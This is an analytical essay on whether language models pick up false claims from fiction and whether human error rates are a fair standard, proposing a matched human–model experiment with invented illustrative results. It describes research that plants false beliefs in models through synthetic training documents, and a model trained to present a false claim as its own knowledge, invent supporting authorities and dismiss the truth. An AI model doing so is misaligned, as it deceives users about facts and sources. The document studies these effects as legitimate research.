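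Famous fiction is safer, probably because models learn about it from more than the stories. Reviews, encyclopedias and fan discussions describe Hogwarts as a school in a series of novels, and a model learns to predict those sentences as it does any others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) raises the possibility that comments about false claims in general, such as those on fact-checking websites, similarly help models group untruthful statements together. In Penman's experiment, by contrast, thousands of documents described Sheeran's victory in detail, and the only correction was a note attached to each one. Penman suggests that such notes may fail partly because they are so short compared with the documents.

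Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that developers usually train models on text without information about where it came from, so models must rely largely on style to tell one kind of source from another. They propose including details such as web addresses during training. This might help a model recognise a realistic story as fiction, though the failure of explicit warnings suggests that a web address alone may not be enough.

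An experimenter could test the explanation by training one model on labelled stories and another on the same stories plus separate articles that describe them as fiction. If the second model treats fewer of the stories' claims as facts, the separate discussion of the stories probably makes the difference.

Models' knowledge of famous characters is also only weak evidence against leakage. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts statements about invented places and people in a separate category, neither true nor false of the real world. A model can put statements about Hogwarts in that category and still pick up a false claim about oceans from a story set there. Readers of the kidnapping story seem to have picked up its claims about health in much the same way.

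The training experiments don't test this directly, because their documents were mostly articles and textbook passages about the false claim itself. To match the human experiments more closely, researchers could train some models on the misleading version of a realistic story and others on the neutral version, then ask them all which ocean is largest, with no story in the prompt.

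## Is human error after reading fiction a fair yardstick for language models?

Comparing language models with human readers is a fair way to explain why models pick up false claims from fiction, but a poor way to decide how many of these errors to accept. Even the explanation is unsettled, because no experiment seems to have had people and models learn from the same stories under comparable conditions.

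One explanation for why language models mistake falsehoods in fiction for facts is that they have a flaw specific to them, perhaps because a program trained to predict text cannot reliably distinguish stories from the real world. Another is that any mind that learns from text will make this mistake, since so much text mixes fact with invention. Anyone who defends a model by saying that people make the same mistakes is relying on the second explanation.

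### What the two claims predict

If either claim is true, we should expect models to pick up some falsehoods from stories, so finding that they do isn't evidence for one claim over the other. But we should expect a different pattern under each claim.

| | If any mind that learns from text leaks | If the failure is peculiar to models |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims leak | Mostly plausible, context-free ones | Absurd claims and plot details too |
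| Prior knowledge | Stops blatant errors better than subtle ones | Makes little difference |
| Warnings | General ones do little, specific ones help | Even specific ones fail |
| Delay | Much of the effect survives other reading | The effect vanishes at once or never fades |
| Memory of the source | Often present, but doesn't prevent leakage | Absent from the start |

Plausibility and prior knowledge seem to affect models much as they affect people. Before training a model on 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how much probability it already gave to each one. On most of their tests, these probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked. Preschoolers' beliefs about talking cats also depended on what they already found believable. Models, like readers, rarely mistake a famous story's setting for a real place.

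The effect of warnings is the best evidence that language models fail differently from people. A specific warning about a historical film greatly reduced the errors viewers took from it, but models often absorb a false claim even when every training document identifies it as false. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on research into "Negation Neglect", describes training documents that included corrections, such as that Noah Lyles, not Ed Sheeran, had won the Olympic 100 metres. Models trained on these documents still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time, averaged over six claims. Presenting the documents as fictitious did not remove the effect either.

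However, the film's viewers saw one short clip, while the models trained on many documents that repeated the falsehood. The wording of the warning may matter too. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a statement that a document was false, but believed its claims significantly less when a note attributed it to a known author of fiction. The suggested reason is that such a note resembles text the models had seen before. If so, models do respond to a fictional frame when it resembles those of real books, but this needs a more careful test.

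The effect of delay is hard to compare between readers and models. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so testing the model two weeks later would show nothing new. Further training on unrelated text would be a closer equivalent to two weeks of a reader's life.

Models seem worse than people at identifying where a claim came from. Slocum and colleagues told trained models that their recent training had included something false and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the planted claim, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. Training had evidently made the claim prominent without marking it as false. Models trained with a method that made the claim less prominent could hardly ever identify it. People can usually trace a claim to a story soon after reading it, although they also tend to say that they already knew the claim.

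Models can go further. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat claims in its prompt as its own knowledge. In one example, it used a false claim to answer an unrelated question, made up authorities to support the claim, and dismissed the truth as outdated.

The evidence so far suggests that people and language models both tend to absorb plausible claims, and that models also make poor use of explicit labels during training. But the experiments with people and with models differed in so many ways that either conclusion could be wrong.

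### What has to match

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem when comparing adults with infants or animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they seem to know it should fall. Firestone (2020) uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does in a particular test (performance).

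Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or giving each a different but equivalent task. For instance, image-recognition programs can only choose from a fixed list of labels, and they make seemingly bizarre choices, confidently labeling some meaningless patterns as familiar objects. When researchers made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

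Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison between people and models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the test sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen repeated the test and gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide for researchers, therefore recommends giving people and models similar tasks and instructions.

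The most obvious difference between the studies of fiction readers and those of language models is the amount of reading. A student picks up a false answer such as "the Atlantic" from a single sentence. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to plant a claim in a model, or about one to five million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly the length of 8 to 40 novels, nearly all of it about one falsehood. Accepting a claim after so much repetition doesn't show that a model is more gullible than the student.

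Putting the story in the prompt avoids this problem, but the model can then use the text while it answers, whereas people in the quiz experiments had to rely on memory. A fair test would therefore compare models that have the story in the prompt with people who can look at the text, and compare models trained on the story with people who must rely on memory.

For a fair comparison, it has to be equally clear to people and models whether a text is presented as fact or fiction. In Green and Brock's experiments, about a third of the students could not say afterwards which they had read. Researchers often give models a web address or a note instead of the cover and blurb a human reader would see. A fair test would give both the same introduction and check that both had understood it.

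For a fair comparison, people and the model must also answer questions about the tested facts equally well before the story. A fact that most adults find obscure may appear in a model's training data as often as those adults have encountered the name of the largest ocean. Researchers can test both before the story and use only the facts on which people and the model do about equally well.

*FictionalQA* (2025) reports that larger models did better than chance on multiple-choice questions about invented documents before being trained on any of them, perhaps because some of the options were more plausible than others. Researchers therefore need a control that leaves out the story's claim for models as well as for people, even when the facts are invented.

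The form of the question can also change the result. In *The Impact of Language and Response Format on Student Endorsement*, Hughes, Lyddy and Kaplan gave 404 students in Europe and North America one of four versions of a questionnaire about psychological misconceptions. European and North American students endorsed between 31% and 43% of the misconceptions when the wording was precise and the options were "true", "false" and "unsure", but between 47% and 59% with vaguer wording and a seven-point scale. A researcher who gave one of these versions to people and the other to a model could create a 16-point difference without any difference in belief.

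### A comparison of myths

A direct comparison of people and models seems at first to favour the models. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether 50 myths were true, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. With neutral wording, the models accepted between 8% and 24% of the myths. The human figures, from an earlier study, were 63% and 51%.

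All 50 statements counted as false, so a model that tended to answer "false" when unsure would have scored well. The statements also come from a well-known book that debunks them, and the models may have trained on the book or on discussions of it. Koopman and Zuccon acknowledge that they can't tell why the models did better.

More importantly, the study provides no direct evidence about fiction, because nobody read a story. It measured how many myths people and models already accepted, whereas leakage is a change in belief caused by a story. A story could easily mislead someone who believes none of the myths, but there is little room to further mislead someone who already believes most of them.

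Another part of the same study shows how much these two things can differ. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage supporting each myth, then put the passage in the prompt and asked again.

| Model | Myths accepted, neutral question | Myths accepted, with a passage supporting the myth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |

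Gemini's rate was one of the lowest at the start and rose by 43 points. This increase isn't leakage from fiction, because the passages argued for the myths and the prompt asked for an answer "given the following information". People did not get the passages, so we can't say whether they would have changed their answers more or less than Gemini did.

People have done better than models in other comparisons of this kind. On *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test about common misconceptions and similar subjects, people gave truthful answers 94% of the time and the best model 58%. That model is long out of date. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel reported that 178 people in Spain made errors on 36.2% of statements about autism, compared with 44.8% for three models.

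The autism study scored people and models differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. The researchers counted each person's rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 as agreement, but recorded the models' answers as percentages of agreement. Their results for individual statements also imply an average human error rate of about 24%, well below the 36.2% they report. People may have done better than the models, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and this study did not involve stories either.

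### A matched experiment

A better experiment would use short stories that together refer to 80 real facts, 40 that both people and the model nearly always know and 40 that both rarely know. Each participant would read misleading versions of 40 references, 20 of them to well-known facts, and neutral versions of the rest. For other participants, the misleading and neutral versions would be swapped.

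People would read each story once. The model would need more exposure, but the researchers could match how much people and the model remember, not the number of readings. They would train the model on retellings until it could answer questions about details such as the captain's name as well as the people could. This follows Firestone's advice about choosing equivalent tasks. The retellings would need to vary, because Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of one text was enough for a model to answer direct questions about a claim but did much less to make it use the claim in its reasoning.

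The researchers would also need to train many copies of the model, with different versions of the stories. Asking one copy the same question 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than like testing 100 people.

Everyone would then answer the same questions without seeing the stories, and could leave an answer blank. The table gives invented results, with leakage in percentage points.

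| Facts | People: misleading | People: neutral | People: leakage | Model: misleading | Model: neutral | Model: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 18% | 2% | 16 | 3% | 1% | 2 |
| Obscure | 40% | 6% | 34 | 52% | 4% | 48 |
| All | 29% | 4% | 25 | 27.5% | 2.5% | 25 |

Leakage is 25 points for both the people and the model, so a researcher who reported only the total would conclude that they were equally prone to it. But the people often gave wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly, while the model almost never did. Nearly all of the model's leakage came from facts it hadn't known, where a careful reader might also have accepted the story's answer. Real results could just as easily show the opposite pattern.

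People and the model might also make mistakes on different facts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy*, describe a way to measure this. They first work out how often two participants would both be right or both be wrong by chance, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of questions that each answers correctly:

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

They then compare this with the agreement they observe:

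κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the two agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

Suppose a reader and a copy of the model, given the same versions of the stories, each answer 30 of the 40 misleading items correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. If 8 of their 10 errors are on the same items, they agree on 36 of the 40, and κ is 0.73. If they share only 2 errors, they agree on 24, and κ is −0.07. Their scores are identical in both cases, but they are misled on mostly the same items only in the first.

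Two people don't make all the same errors, so a low κ between a person and a model would not be enough to show that the model's failure is peculiar. When Geirhos and colleagues tested image-recognition programs on line drawings, κ averaged 0.32 between two people and 0.55 between two programs, but was close to zero between a person and a program. In the experiment on fiction, the researchers would similarly need to compare κ between a person and a model with κ between two people.

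They could then repeat the test after giving some participants a general warning, correcting a particular error for others, and telling a third group just before the quiz to ignore anything they knew only from the stories. To study delay, they could retest people after two weeks and train the model on unrelated text between its tests. Everyone would also say where they had learned each answer.

If people and the model showed similar patterns of error throughout, it would be hard to argue that the model's failure was peculiar. If the model kept repeating errors that people dropped after a correction, the difference would probably be deep. Firestone gives a similar example from animal research. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He still failed to learn its grammar,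 which made a real difference in ability more likely.

### Explaining leakage and excusing it

If the experiment found that people and models leak in exactly the same way, that would help explain the models' errors but would not make them acceptable. Lack of sleep explains many mistakes by doctors, but hospitals still have good reason to limit doctors' shifts. A failure that only models show may also be harmless if it is rare or easy to notice. We therefore need separate arguments to decide how much leakage to accept, whether or not it resembles human error.

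The case for a human standard begins with what users would do without a model. Someone with a question about a historical event may instead ask a friend who has watched films about it. If the model repeats fewer of the films' errors than the friend, the user is better off asking the model. Withholding the model until it repeats none of those errors would leave the user worse informed in the meantime.

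People may also expect more of models than of one another. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet. Someone shocked that a model believed a document labelled as false may not know that students warned about errors in a story still repeated them.

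To meet a standard of no leakage at all, a developer might try training a model to disregard everything in novels, but the model would then miss the accurate history and geography that many of them contain. If models, like students, learn true and false facts from stories about equally well, they may be unable to learn from fiction without some leakage.

This case is strongest when the model is compared with the people it would replace. Undergraduates who read stories for course credit are a reasonable stand-in for a friend, but not for a reference librarian who can look things up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people provided the human results, their qualifications, and what resources they could use. A claim that a model leaks no more from fiction than people do should include the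 same details.

Models should arguably be held to a stricter standard than people because a model can mislead everyone who asks it, while a reader who thinks the Atlantic is the largest ocean may mislead only a few friends. A model's error is also harder to correct by asking again. Suppose three friends each have a 25% chance of repeating a film's false version of an event, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them repeat it is about 16%. Three copies of the same model are likely to give the same answer, so asking all three may leave the risk close to 25%. Friends who have seen the same film will share some errors too, but probably fewer than copies of the same model.

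Users also have less chance to judge where a model's answer came from. A friend may mention that she learned something from a film, but a model usually states a claim it learned in training without naming the source, so the user has no reason to discount it.

The strongest argument for a stricter standard is that a model may be able to avoid leakage when told to, even if people mostly can't. Readers have a decent excuse for leakage, because they can't check every remark while following a plot. But suppose that, in the matched experiment, the instruction to ignore the stories reduced people's leakage from 25 points to 20 and the model's from 25 to 4. The model would then be able to keep fiction separate from fact, and its developer could easily include the instruction in every conversation. It would be odd to accept 25 points of leakage from the model just because people can't do much better.

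Models seem to have some of this ability when the text is in the prompt, but they don't seem to use it during training. A stricter standard for training would ask more of developers, who choose the documents and the training method. Similarly, if an encyclopedia stated that the Atlantic was the largest ocean, its editors could not excuse the error by showing that a quarter of their readers would have made it too.

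Defenders of the human standard can reply that scale increases a model's benefits as well as its harms. If a model gives millions of people better answers than they would otherwise get, its remaining errors may be worth accepting for now. That is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't justify leaving in an error that the developer can easily remove. For factual questions, the stricter standard therefore seems right wherever a remedy exists. Until one does, human error rates are more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model.

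The stricter standard should not apply inside the story. A user who asks a model to continue a sea adventure in which the Atlantic is the largest ocean presumably wants it to keep that premise. If she then asks for help with her geography homework, the model should tell her that the Pacific is the largest. Interrupting the adventure to correct her would also be a mistake, because the premise is part of the fiction.
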